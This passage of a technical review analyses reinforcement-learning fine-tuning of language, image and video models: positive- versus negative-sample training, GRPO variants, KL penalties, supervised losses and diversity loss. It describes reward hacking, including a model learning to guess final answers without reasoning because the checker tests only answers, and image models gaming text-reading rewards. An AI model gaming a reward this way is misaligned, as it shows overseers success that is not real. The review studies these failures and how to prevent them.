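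The difference must therefore come from using a limited number of samples and taking several steps on each batch. Positive-only training raises the probability of whichever correct answers happen to be sampled, whereas negative-only training lowers the probability of the sampled wrong answers and raises that of correct answers according to their current probabilities. The contrast is greatest on problems the model always solves, where negative-only training has no failures to learn from and stops, while positive-only training keeps reinforcing whichever solutions are sampled. These updates cancel on average, but over many rounds the random errors make the output less diverse, as in the earlier analysis of repeated selection with small samples.

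Negative-only training avoids the random part of the narrowing, but it still systematically favours the more common of two correct answers, raising the ratio from 1.7 to 2.0.

Problems that the model never solves create the opposite difficulty. Every sample is wrong, so training makes each failed attempt less likely without any information about what would succeed. Xiong and colleagues found that such problems harm training with ordinary REINFORCE. Removing them from the Llama model's training improved the reward more than any other single change. Removing the problems with only correct answers did little for the reward by itself. GRPO skips both kinds automatically, because the advantages in a group are all zero when its scores are all equal. According to Xiong and colleagues, this explains most of GRPO's lead over REINFORCE, and dividing by the standard deviation adds almost nothing.

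This also helps to reconcile the two studies. Failures are more informative when the model also has a reasonable chance of success. If a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, a group of four samples will be all wrong in 66 per cent of cases. A small model on hard problems will produce many such groups, whereas the stronger Qwen model on MATH will produce far fewer.

### Models that need both kinds of sample

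Most of the evidence for negative-only training comes from models that were already good at mathematics. Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (December 2025). To train on both positive and negative samples, they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model from the earlier experiment, on only positive or only negative samples raised the training reward, but DAPO raised it more. Negative-only training did about as well as DAPO at pass@32. A Qwen model that had already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, got worse when trained on either kind of sample alone and improved steadily only when trained on both.

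Qwen3-8B-Base failed differently with each method. With positive-only training, its reward fell sharply, then recovered as the model learned to guess answers without working through the problem. Tang and colleagues call this reward hacking. It can happen even when answers are checkable, because the checker tests only the final answer, not the reasoning. With negative-only training, the reward fluctuated and the model eventually produced garbled characters. Penalising wrong answers moves probability to other tokens, eventually including some that make no sense.

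These results limit the claim about negative-only training, but they support the link between training on successes and sharper output distributions. On the distilled model, entropy fell quickly with positive-only training and stayed higher with negative-only training. Tang and colleagues also counted short word sequences in the outputs. Positive-only training gave the largest share of sequences already seen in earlier correct answers, and negative-only training gave the largest share of entirely new ones. The share of new sequences should be interpreted with some caution, because garbled text also counts as new.

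The effect of a success depends on which tokens it reinforces. Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of the most and least likely tokens separately and found four effects:

| | Likely tokens | Unlikely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| More weight in correct answers | Entropy falls faster | Entropy rises |
| More weight in wrong answers | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

The pattern makes sense because raising the probability of an unlikely token, or lowering that of a very likely one, makes the distribution more even. Training a model to imitate its own answers usually makes its distribution less even, because most tokens in those answers are already likely.

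Their method, A3PO, gives extra weight to unlikely tokens in correct answers and likely tokens in wrong ones, and reduces the extra weight as training proceeds. Its accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five benchmarks, was 40.4 per cent, compared with 36.3 for DAPO and 37.4 for the method of Zhu and colleagues with a weight of 0.1 on successes. The three methods ranked in the same order on the other two models. Learning from successes therefore need not reduce entropy if the weight falls on tokens the model rarely chooses.

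### Easy problems and the number of correct samples

Models produce more correct answers to easy problems than to hard ones, so training on every correct answer gives easy problems more influence. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) measured the harm from this imbalance. They trained models to recognise correct code without running it. Each prompt contained two to five programs, and the model had to reason about them and then identify the only one that passed all its tests.

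For a 14-billion-parameter model, the average accuracy on four test sets was:

| | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 32.1 |
| RAFT on all correct answers | 51.2 |
| RAFT++ | 60.4 |
| RAFT on at most five correct answers per prompt | 67.2 |
| GRPO | 80.5 |

Capping the number of correct answers raised accuracy by 16 points, leaving a gap of 13 points between the capped version and GRPO. Venkatkrishna and colleagues attribute the poor result without a cap to overfitting on easy examples.

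The model wrote 16 answers per prompt. To show how strongly the rules differ, the table gives the calculated total weight that each rule puts on the correct answers to one prompt. For GRPO, this weight is the sum of those answers' advantages.

| Correct answers out of 16 | All correct answers | At most five | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 8.0 |
| 14 | 14 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 16 | 5 | 0 |

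Without a cap, a prompt that the model always answers correctly has eight times the influence of one that it answers correctly twice. The cap reduces this to two and a half times, while GRPO gives no influence to a prompt that is always answered correctly.

The same differences appear in what each rule maximises. A supervised loss on all the model's own correct samples raises the chance of success $p$ itself, averaged over prompts. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* derives that GRPO, when the groups are large and answers score 0 or 1, instead maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. If each prompt's correct samples have the same total weight, however many there are, the gradient becomes

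$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ correct}\big] = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla \log p$$

so the supervised loss maximises $\log p$. At $p = 0.1$, a given improvement in $p$ counts 1 time under the first rule, 3.3 times under GRPO and 10 times under equal weighting. A cap on correct samples moves the supervised loss part of the way from the first rule to the last.

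Negative samples still mattered after the cap. GRPO beat RAFT by 12 to 13 points for models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a majority vote over eight answers from a RAFT model was less accurate than a single answer from the corresponding GRPO model. But at 14 billion parameters the two scored almost the same on an outside benchmark for judging code, at 85.7 and 85.3 per cent, so the size of the advantage depends on the test. Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not measure how varied the models' reasoning was, and their result concerns overfitting more than mode collapse.

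### Open-ended answers

Answers can also be split into successes and failures without a checker. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions and scored each answer on format, word overlap with a reference answer, similarity in meaning to that reference, and reasoning quality as judged by another language model. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least the average of its group.

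Positive-only training again lowered entropy quickly and shortened the answers, while negative-only training kept entropy higher and lengthened them. On CMD, one of the two test sets, the language model judge gave positive-only training the highest score, 0.783, compared with 0.649 for GRPO and 0.544 for negative-only training, but positive-only training had the lowest word overlap and similarity in meaning. On the other test set, RJUA, the judge scored positive-only training and GRPO almost equally, at 0.738 and 0.744.

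Overlap measures how close an answer is to one reference text, so a model that always repeated the reference would score perfectly. The lower overlap therefore does not show a narrower range of answers, although Zeng and colleagues interpret it that way. The entropy curves are better evidence of narrowing here, though they have the limits of any entropy measure.

The study also compared fixed weights for positive and negative samples. The best result on RJUA, a word overlap of 0.337, came from giving negative samples five times the weight of positive ones. Training on negative samples alone reached 0.327. The difference could easily be noise, since it is no larger than the gap between two figures the paper gives for GRPO on the same test, 0.301 and 0.312. On mathematics, Tang and colleagues got their best validation results by giving negative samples twice the weight of positive ones, and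 Zhu and colleagues gave them ten times the weight. The results of all these studies favor giving negative samples more weight, but they do not support any particular ratio.

### Outside demonstrations and reinforcement together

A model that learns only from its own successes cannot imitate a solution it never finds, but demonstrations from a stronger model can supply one. SRFT (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on such demonstrations and on its own answers at the same time. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, along with eight of the model's own answers per prompt.

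The loss has four parts. One is an ordinary supervised loss on the demonstrations. Another adds the demonstrations to the group of the model's own answers and applies a GRPO-style loss to them. The last two raise the probability of the model's own correct answers and lower that of its wrong ones. Two of the weights depend on the model's current entropy $H$:

$$w_{\text{demo}} = 0.5\,e^{-H}, \qquad w_{\text{own}} = 0.1\,e^{H}$$

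The first weight multiplies the supervised loss on demonstrations, and the second multiplies the loss on the model's own correct answers. When entropy rises from 0.2 to 1, the first weight falls from 0.41 to 0.18 and the second rises from 0.12 to 0.27. The model therefore learns more from demonstrations when its entropy is low and more from its own correct answers when its entropy is high.

Adding a demonstration to the group helps most when all the model's own answers are wrong, because the model would normally learn nothing from such a group under GRPO. When one correct demonstration is added to eight wrong answers, the demonstration has an advantage of +2.83 and each wrong answer has −0.35. A correct demonstration lowers the advantages of the model's own answers because it raises the group's average reward, although Fu and colleagues write that good demonstrations raise the advantages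 of the whole group. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, adding a correct demonstration lowers the advantage of the correct ones from 1 to 0.89.

The model learns little about unfamiliar tokens from this part of the loss. Fu and colleagues set the probability of each token under the stronger model to 1, so the probability ratio equals the token's probability under the model in training. A token with a probability of 0.01 receives a hundredth of the gradient it would receive from an unweighted supervised loss. The model therefore learns new kinds of solution mainly from the supervised part.

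The table compares the average accuracy of several methods on five mathematics benchmarks and three tests from other fields. LUFFY is an earlier method that adds reasoning from stronger models to the GRPO group and adjusts the balance between imitation and the model's own exploration.

| | Mathematics (%) | Other fields (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3 | 49.7 |
| Supervised loss on demonstrations | 54.3 | 49.2 |
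| Supervised loss, then GRPO | 54.5 | 54.6 |
| LUFFY | 55.5 | 57.8 |
| SRFT | 59.5 | 62.5 |

All four methods with demonstrations beat GRPO in mathematics. The demonstrations came from a much stronger model, so the gain reflects better information as well as the benefit of combining the losses. SRFT's lead over the sequential method and LUFFY is more informative, because all three used the same 46,000 problems.

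To test the entropy-based weights, Fu and colleagues replaced each in turn with a constant of 1. In this comparison, accuracy in mathematics fell from the 59.1 per cent reported for SRFT to 55.1 per cent when the weight on demonstrations was fixed, and to 56.2 per cent when the weight on the model's own successes was fixed. But the constants were much larger than the weights they replaced, because the weight on demonstrations can never exceed 0.5 and the other reaches 1 only at an entropy of 2.3. The test shows that a weight of 1 was too high, but not whether a smaller constant, such as 0.2, would have done as well as the adaptive weights.

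### Entropy from demonstrations and from the model's own successes

Demonstrations can raise or lower entropy, depending on the model that learns from them. When Fu and colleagues trained the untuned Qwen model on demonstrations, its entropy rose briefly and then fell steadily. When they first tuned the model with reinforcement learning, which left it with very low entropy, supervised training raised its entropy sharply before a slow decline. Learning from its own successes reduced the model's entropy quickly from the start.

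The supervised loss pulls the model towards the distribution of the samples it is trained on. Suppose the model begins 98 per cent of its solutions with algebra and 2 per cent with a diagram, while the demonstrations use each half of the time. Imitating the demonstrations raises the entropy of that choice from 0.10 to 0.69 nats. If both methods worked equally well, the model's own correct solutions would still be about 98 per cent algebra, so imitating them would not make diagrams more common. Demonstrations that always used algebra would lower the entropy.

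One exception among self-generated samples is the experiment by Rath and colleagues described earlier, in which entropy rose when they trained a model on the shortest of its own correct solutions. Choosing the shortest solutions may have made the training samples differ from the model's usual output, much as outside demonstrations do.

Higher entropy did not always come with higher accuracy. In one set of runs by Fu and colleagues, supervised training after reinforcement learning lowered average accuracy from 49.4 to 37.4 per cent, while the reverse order reached 52.5 per cent. With SRFT, entropy stayed more stable than with reinforcement learning alone, and accuracy also rose. Each of its two weights gives more influence to the loss that moves entropy back towards the middle. The results show that the model remained less certain, but they do not show that it could solve a wider range of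 problems, because they do not include pass@k at large k.

### Samples from the initial model and the choice of divergence

Demonstrations from the initial model can help the tuned model recover solutions it has stopped using, though they provide no new abilities. Li and colleagues' method, DPH-RL, applies this idea by replacing the usual reverse KL penalty with a divergence that pushes the tuned model to cover more of the initial model's output, such as the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With the forward KL, this amounts to a supervised loss on the initial model's samples. Developers can draw these samples in advance, so they don't need to keep a second model running during training.

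In experiments on mathematics and writing SQL queries, DPH-RL improved both pass@1 and pass@k and prevented the loss of skills in other fields. This is the most direct evidence from checkable tasks that a supervised loss can protect diversity when its samples come from the reference model. By contrast, positive-only training, which applies the same kind of loss to the tuned model's own samples, lowered pass@256.

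Li and colleagues argue that the reverse KL speeds up the loss of diversity by narrowing the model. This does not follow from the target distributions when correct answers have equal rewards, because both the reverse and forward KL preserve the initial model's ratio between those answers. Sampling is a better explanation. A reverse KL penalty is estimated from the tuned model's own samples, so a solution that no longer appears in them contributes nothing to the estimate. A forward KL penalty uses the initial model's samples, which still contain that solution, so training on them keeps raising its probability.

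The usual reverse KL penalty also has a second weakness, which *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* identifies. GRPO usually applies the penalty to each token separately, but an early token also affects how far the rest of the answer departs from the reference model. The correct gradient for token $i$ therefore replaces the advantage $A_i$ with

$$A_i - \beta\sum_{j\ge i}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

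Suppose the token that selects a method has a log-ratio of 0.1, and the next 100 tokens average 0.05. The usual penalty adjusts the first token using only the 0.1, while the full sum is 5.1. Adding the later terms improved pass@16 in the paper's main experiment with a large model, and kept entropy higher than the usual penalty did. If a study finds that the forward KL works better than the usual reverse KL, the result may therefore reflect a flaw in how GRPO applies the penalty as well as a difference between the divergences.

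## Experiments on image and video models

The reward for an image or video usually comes from a network trained to predict what people like. Such a network makes more errors for a model to exploit than a program that checks mathematics answers, so experiments on images and video test more directly whether a supervised loss prevents reward hacking. Adding the denoising loss, the supervised loss of diffusion models, to a reward is an old idea. Following *ImageReward*, for example, *Bridging the Gap* (2024) added the pretraining loss to a reward loss to keep an image model from overfitting to the reward.

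The most detailed evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, whose method, DDRL, replaces the KL penalty with the denoising loss. Their experiments used about a million GPU hours and about 9,600 blind comparisons by human voters.

### Rewards and votes for video

Ye and colleagues tuned two versions of the video model Cosmos2.5, with 2 and 14 billion parameters, on two rewards. The first reward is the average of three scores from VideoAlign, a vision-language model that rates how well a video matches the prompt, its visual quality and its motion quality. The second averages five automatic VBench scores for subject consistency, background consistency, motion smoothness, aesthetic quality and image quality. The supervised samples were real videos from the dataset used earlier to fine-tune the models, so the models had already learned from this dataset before reward tuning.

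The two competing methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, apply GRPO to the denoising steps. Flow-GRPO has a reverse KL penalty. DanceGRPO has no penalty but starts all outputs for a prompt from the same random noise.

In a first trial, people compared videos from the smaller model after 256 iterations of training with videos from the untuned model. Against DanceGRPO and two versions of Flow-GRPO, the untuned model won between 32 and 84 per cent of the votes and lost between 4 and 8 per cent, with the rest ties. DDRL beat the untuned model by 32 to 16 per cent. All these percentages are even, which would fit about 50 votes per comparison. With so few votes, chance could explain DDRL's lead but not the other methods' losses.

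For the main comparison, Ye and colleagues reduced the competitors' hacking by halving the training time for every method. They also tried several penalty strengths for Flow-GRPO and lowered the learning rate for the larger model. Fifteen people then voted in blind comparisons between DDRL's videos and those of each other model, with ties allowed. The table gives DDRL's lead, its percentage of wins minus the other model's. The paper's worked example contains an arithmetic error (with 40 per cent wins and 18 per cent losses, the lead is given as 32 instead of 22), but the definition is clear. "Text" means the model started from a text prompt alone, and "image" means it also received a first frame.

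| | Reward, untuned | Reward, DanceGRPO | Reward, Flow-GRPO | Reward, DDRL | DDRL's lead over untuned | Over DanceGRPO | Over Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, VideoAlign, text | 0.408 | 0.715 | 0.408 | 0.604 | 22.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| 2B, VideoAlign, image | 0.079 | 0.254 | 0.069 | 0.177 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| 2B, VBench, text | 0.830 | 0.849 | 0.830 | 0.842 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 2B, VBench, image | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.807 | 0.819 | 15.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
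| 14B, VideoAlign, text | 0.359 | 0.494 | 0.476 | 0.555 | 8.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 14B, VideoAlign, image | 0.058 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.134 | 12.5 | 5.9 | 11.6 |
| 14B, VBench, text | 0.820 | 0.834 | 0.829 | 0.835 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| 14B, VBench, image | 0.813 | 0.818 | 0.808 | 0.819 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

DDRL leads in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10 points over the untuned model, 8 over Flow-GRPO and 6 over DanceGRPO. If the votes were spread evenly, each comparison had about 400. If half of those were ties, as in several of the earlier comparisons, each lead is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so more than half of the 24 leads could individually be due to chance. Each average combines eight times as many votes and is much less uncertain, but the averages cover only four trained DDRL models, one for each combination of model size and reward. About half of the voters had co-written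 the paper. The votes were blind, but these voters may have recognised the strong colours typical of DanceGRPO.

The paper treats a higher reward combined with fewer votes as a general sign of hacking. In five of the eight settings, DanceGRPO has a higher reward than DDRL but loses the vote. The shorter training still seems to have improved DanceGRPO's videos, because in seven settings it lost to DDRL by less than the untuned model did. Only a direct vote between DanceGRPO and the untuned model could confirm this, because preferences among three models can be circular.

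The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the denoising loss, because the training setups differed in other ways. Flow-GRPO trained on all 10 denoising steps and used classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence, while DDRL trained on half of 20 steps without guidance. The cleanest test would be to train DDRL without its supervised loss, but the published ablations do not include this.

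Those ablations instead cover training time and compute. Doubling the training to 256 iterations raised DDRL's VideoAlign reward for text prompts from 0.604 to 0.627, and Ye and colleagues report no loss of quality in additional votes. Computing the denoising loss once per output, instead of at every trained step, nearly halved the number of network evaluations. The reward rose slightly for text prompts, to 0.636, but fell from 0.180 to 0.143 for image prompts, although Ye and colleagues call this method equally effective.

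### How a higher reward can lose the vote

The VideoAlign reward is an average, so a large gain in one score can hide a loss in another. The appendix gives the separate scores for the smaller model with text prompts:

| | Text alignment | Motion quality | Visual quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.69 | −0.45 | −0.01 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 1.50 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.715 |
| Flow-GRPO | 1.67 | −0.43 | −0.02 | 0.408 |
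| DDRL | 1.76 | −0.19 | 0.24 | 0.604 |

DanceGRPO gained 0.61 in motion quality and 0.50 in visual quality but lost 0.19 in text alignment. Its average score still rose by 0.31 because the gains in quality outweighed the loss, although better colours would not make up for it to a viewer who cares about the prompt. In one example, the prompt described a paintbrush spinning and lifting red paint from a sheet. DanceGRPO's video did not follow the prompt but received a reward of 1.19, compared with 0.57 for the untuned model. DDRL gained less in motion and visual quality but improved on all three scores.

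Ye and colleagues report that DanceGRPO reduces text alignment by 16 per cent for text prompts and 28 per cent for image prompts, but the scores in their appendix imply reductions of 11 and 7 per cent. Percentages are a poor measure here anyway, because the scores can be negative and their zero point is arbitrary.

A method can lose the vote even without trading one score for another. With the larger model, Flow-GRPO, like DDRL, improved on all three scores for both kinds of prompt. For image prompts, its average reward was 0.128, almost the same as DDRL's 0.134, yet it lost the vote by 11.6 points. This is probably because its videos have a fault that none of the scores measures well. Ye and colleagues describe the videos as blurry and jittery, sometimes with a visible grid pattern.

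The VBench reward has a different weakness. A nearly motionless clip can do well on three of its five scores: subject consistency, background consistency and motion smoothness. On the smaller model with text prompts, DanceGRPO matched or beat the untuned model on all five scores but still lost to DDRL by 6.9 points in the votes. Checking each component of a reward therefore helps find trade-offs, but it cannot replace the votes.

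### Text rendering with the base model's own images

In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues trained the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text correctly. The reward came from a program that reads the text in the image and compares it with the text requested. The supervised samples were images the base model had generated in advance. Their text was often misspelt, but their backgrounds were rich and realistic.

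The table compares versions with similar text accuracy. ImageReward, CLIPScore (match to the prompt) and PickScore (predicted human preference) were not used in training.

| | Text accuracy | CLIPScore | PickScore | ImageReward | DDRL's lead in votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.566 | 0.321 | 0.865 | 1.13 | – |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 0.309 | 0.837 | 0.80 | 53.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | 0.313 | 0.855 | 1.03 | 22.1 |
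| DDRL | 0.823 | 0.320 | 0.865 | 1.14 | 0 |

DDRL scored about 2 points lower on text accuracy but kept its other scores almost exactly at their original level. The competing methods simplified their pictures and filled them with large, centred captions, which are easier for the program to read. DDRL learned to spell even though it imitated images with faulty text, because the reward corrected the text while the supervised loss preserved the parts of the picture that the reward did not measure. This is good evidence that samples from the reference model can protect against hacking when suitable real data is unavailable.

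The experiment provides much less evidence about output diversity. Ye and colleagues infer from the high scores on the other measures that DDRL preserved diversity, but those measures rate one image at a time, so they cannot reveal mode collapse. The appendix contains no direct measure of diversity either. It lists standard deviations beside the average video rewards, but these show how much the reward varies, not how much the videos differ from each other. If they measured diversity, DanceGRPO would be the most diverse method on the smaller model with VideoAlign and text prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.683, compared to 0.594 for DDRL and 0.520 before tuning.

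### One stage of training and a warning sign

DDRL contains both losses, so Ye and colleagues tested whether it could replace the usual two stages of supervised training and reward training. They trained one model with 20,000 iterations of supervised training and then DDRL. They trained the other with DDRL directly from the pretrained model, using supervised samples from the same dataset.

The direct and two-stage approaches reached similar VideoAlign rewards and almost equal denoising losses, at 0.119 and 0.121 respectively. The direct approach needed far fewer examples, since the DDRL runs used at most about 8,000 different videos. It saved less computation, because generating videos for the reward took up most of the computation in both cases. The paper reports no human votes for this comparison, and the low denoising loss is weak evidence of quality because both models were trained to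 reduce it.

The denoising loss may be more useful as a warning sign for methods that do not train on it. Ye and colleagues found that outputs were mostly hacked when this loss had risen by more than 10 per cent after tuning. They also list a steep rise in the reward and a sharp fall in its standard deviation. They treat all three only as indications, and say they have not yet found a reliable automatic test.

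### What a KL penalty does by itself

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, conclude that a KL penalty slows reward hacking mainly by slowing all of training. In their experiments, rewards based on human preferences led to recurring styles and colours, while a reward that checked for requested objects led to simplified or missing backgrounds. The KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but when runs with and without it had reached similar rewards, their images had similar faults. This observation is qualitative, but it has the advantage of comparing runs at similar rewards. Adding a second reward delayed the faults and made them less severe, but they could still dominate the images if training continued long enough.

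Scores collected in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) are consistent with this. Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore reached almost the same reward with a KL penalty (23.31) as without it (23.41), and neither version was clearly better. The version with the penalty had a slightly higher ImageReward (1.28 compared with 1.24) but a lower aesthetic score (5.92 compared with 6.15).

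In the text-rendering experiment, by contrast, the KL penalty seems to have done more than delay the hacking. The DanceGRPO version used there was Flow-GRPO without the penalty and with shared starting noise. Both methods reached the same text accuracy, but Flow-GRPO did better on all three other scores and lost to DDRL by 22 points instead of 53. The shared noise could also have caused this difference. *GARDO* (2025) also reports that GRPO without a penalty did badly on diversity and on scores it had not trained on. A KL penalty may help more against some faults in a reward than others, and none of these studies shows that it prevents hacking.

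Part of the difficulty is that the penalty does not act directly on the finished images. It compares the denoising paths of the two models, where a path is the whole sequence of noisy images that leads to the final one. Writing $\tau$ for the path and $x_0$ for the finished image, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\tau)\Vert p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\big) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\Vert p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\tau\mid x_0)\Vert p_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid x_0)\big)\Big]$$

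The second part is positive when the tuned model reaches the same images by different paths, so the penalty can restrict training even when the images have not changed.

*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the KL penalty and adds a term computed from the finished images. One version gives each image a bonus for differing from its group's average, as measured by DreamSim. Another compares the distribution of images with that of the original model. The resulting models had up to 29 per cent more DreamSim diversity than models tuned to the same reward with the KL penalty alone. A version trained on DreamSim diversity should do well on that measure, so the version that compares distributions without DreamSim is a better test. It had 9 per cent more diversity than the KL penalty alone when both reached a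 score of 0.95 on GenEval, the test for requested objects. Tuning with only a KL penalty therefore loses some diversity that could be kept at the same reward.

Some faults may come from the training algorithm, not from errors in the reward. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) point out that Flow-GRPO learns from random changes at each denoising step. On average these changes raise the reward, but most of each update is noise that does not affect it. The noise can accumulate until the images contain visible artefacts, as they observed in long Flow-GRPO runs. Their method generates two similar images and moves the model from the worse one towards the better one, and it reached higher rewards with fewer artefacts. They mention a KL penalty and a pretraining loss as partial remedies for unwanted drift.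 DDRL's supervised loss may therefore help partly by correcting random drift, and a less noisy algorithm might need that loss less.

### The comparison with DPOK

*DPOK* (2023) was an early method for tuning image models by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) compared it with *iADD*, a method that needs no such penalty. iADD first trains only a few of the denoising steps and gradually adds more. While generating training images, it abandons unpromising partial images and continues promising ones in several directions.

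The reward was how well the image matched the prompt, and the diversity measure was a version of the Inception Score, which is higher when individual images are distinctive and the whole set is varied. Untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a reward of 0.357 and a diversity of 1.307. DPOK had 0.358 and 1.286, so it lost diversity for almost no gain in reward. iADD with an added KL penalty had 0.380 and 1.300.

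Neupane and colleagues say they measured diversity at a fixed reward of 0.38 and reward at a fixed diversity of 1.285, but the figures for DPOK do not fit this. If DPOK's diversity was 1.286 at a reward of 0.38, its reward at a diversity of 1.285 should also have been about 0.38, not 0.358. Each row probably describes a single version of the model, chosen by one criterion or the other. iADD leads on both measures, so the ranking holds, but the size of its advantage at equal reward is unknown.

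The comparison also lacks a version of DPOK without its penalty, so it does not show what the penalty contributed. The closest evidence is a related test on prompts about animals, in which iADD without a KL penalty had a reward of 0.383 and a diversity of 1.304, both slightly better than with one. The gain over simpler methods required more compute. iADD needed 7.4 GPU hours to reach a reward that DDPO, the basic reinforcement learning method, reached in 2.6.

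### Preference pairs and the denoising loss

DPO for diffusion models has the same weakness as DPO for text. Let $e_w$ be the denoising error on the preferred image minus the reference model's error on the same image, and $e_l$ the same difference for the rejected image. The loss is then

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,(e_w-e_l)\big)\big]$$

and it falls whenever $e_l$ grows faster than $e_w$. If the error on the preferred image rises by 0.02 and the error on the rejected image by 0.10, the loss improves although the model has become worse at both.

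Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, observed this in Stable Diffusion 1.5. During DPO training both errors tended to rise, and the generated images eventually became oversaturated. Their remedy multiplies the gradient for the rejected image by a factor $\lambda$. With $g_w$ and $g_l$ as the gradients of the two errors, a small step does not increase the error on the preferred image if

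$$\lambda \le \frac{\lVert g_w\rVert^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

whenever the product in the denominator is positive. If that product is 1.5 times $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, the factor must be at most 0.67. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred image could achieve the same thing by raising its weight by half, since the two gradients would again have a ratio of 3 to 2. At this threshold the two remedies move the model in the same direction and differ only in the size of the step. In practice the method estimates $\lambda$ from gradients with respect to the network's output, which are much cheaper to compute, and adds a safety margin.

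A supervised loss on a whole dataset can also stop both errors from rising. Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, tested this on diffusion models that generate movements for simulated robots. They trained each model to imitate a dataset of movements and then tuned it on preference pairs in three ways. The first combined the preference loss with the denoising loss on the dataset, which amounts to a forward KL penalty. The second used ordinary DPO for diffusion models, which derives from a reverse KL penalty. The third had no regularisation. The table shows the average change in success rate or score relative to before preference tuning.

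| Task | Forward KL (%) | Reverse KL (%) | None (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | +40 | +22 | −42 |
| Opening a drawer | +47 | +7 | −74 |
| Pressing a button | +59 | +61 | −100 |
| Walking on two legs | +75 | −89 | −95 |
| Hopping | +65 | −34 | −98 |
| Running (two-legged "half cheetah") | +15 | −45 | −101 |

The forward KL did better on five of the six tasks and was the only method that improved all of them. On the two tasks where Shan and colleagues tracked denoising errors, ordinary DPO raised the errors on both preferred and rejected movements, while the denoising loss kept them near their original level. This supports the earlier argument that DPO's reference model does not keep preferred samples likely in absolute terms, but it does not show that every reverse KL penalty is worse, because reinforcement learning can apply such a penalty directly to the model's own samples.

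Two details may have contributed to the result. The supervised samples included rejected movements as well as preferred ones, so the loss preserved the whole range of the data. Shan and colleagues also placed the denoising loss inside the logistic function with the preference term, so the two parts of the gradient shrink together, whereas a separate supervised loss with a fixed weight eventually dominates. The study did not measure the diversity of the movements, and its results may not apply to images.

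A supervised loss helps an image model only if the training images are worth imitating. Fu and colleagues compared DPO with plain supervised training on preferred images. They used the same preference dataset for an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a stronger one, SDXL.

| | SD 1.5, HPS v2 | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, HPS v2 | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.270 | −0.05 | 0.290 | 0.90 |
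| Supervised training on preferred images | 0.284 | 0.66 | 0.288 | 0.85 |
| DPO | 0.274 | 0.17 | 0.293 | 1.02 |
| DPO with the limit on rejected images | 0.283 | 0.62 | 0.294 | 1.03 |

On the older model, imitating the preferred images beat DPO by a wide margin and slightly beat its improved version. On SDXL, imitation made both scores worse than before tuning. The most likely explanation is that the preferred images were better than what the older model usually produced, but no better than SDXL's own. DPO could still learn from the difference between the two images in a pair, while the supervised loss trained SDXL to imitate the preferred images.

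## Tested ways of balancing quality and diversity

Remedies for lost diversity change the supervised loss, the reward, or the samples a model learns from. Their developers usually compared each remedy with the same kind of training without it, so a remedy that worked there may behave differently when training combines a supervised loss with a reward. Any gain in diversity should also be checked against changes in quality.

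### Candidates that the current model would rarely draw

RefMix changes how an image model produces its own training samples. It builds on three methods, NFT, AWM and RAM, which train the model on noised versions of its own images and weight each image according to its reward. With NFT and AWM, an image that scores below the average for its prompt gets a negative weight, so training moves the model away from it.

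Kim and colleagues use 24 images per prompt. The current model generates six of them from start to finish. For the other 18, the reference model carries out roughly the first tenth of the denoising steps and the current model does the rest. The early steps largely settle the layout, so the reference model can begin a composition that the current model has almost stopped producing, and the current model completes it in a style that gets a high reward.

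Suppose the tuned model draws a car from the side once in 1,000 images, while the reference model begins a side view once in 20. An ordinary pool of 24 images contains a side view about 2 per cent of the time. A RefMix pool contains one about 60 per cent of the time, if the tuned model keeps the views that the reference model begins. RefMix uses the same number of denoising steps. It also needs no second copy of the model in memory, because the reference model is the same network with its small set of tuned weights switched off.

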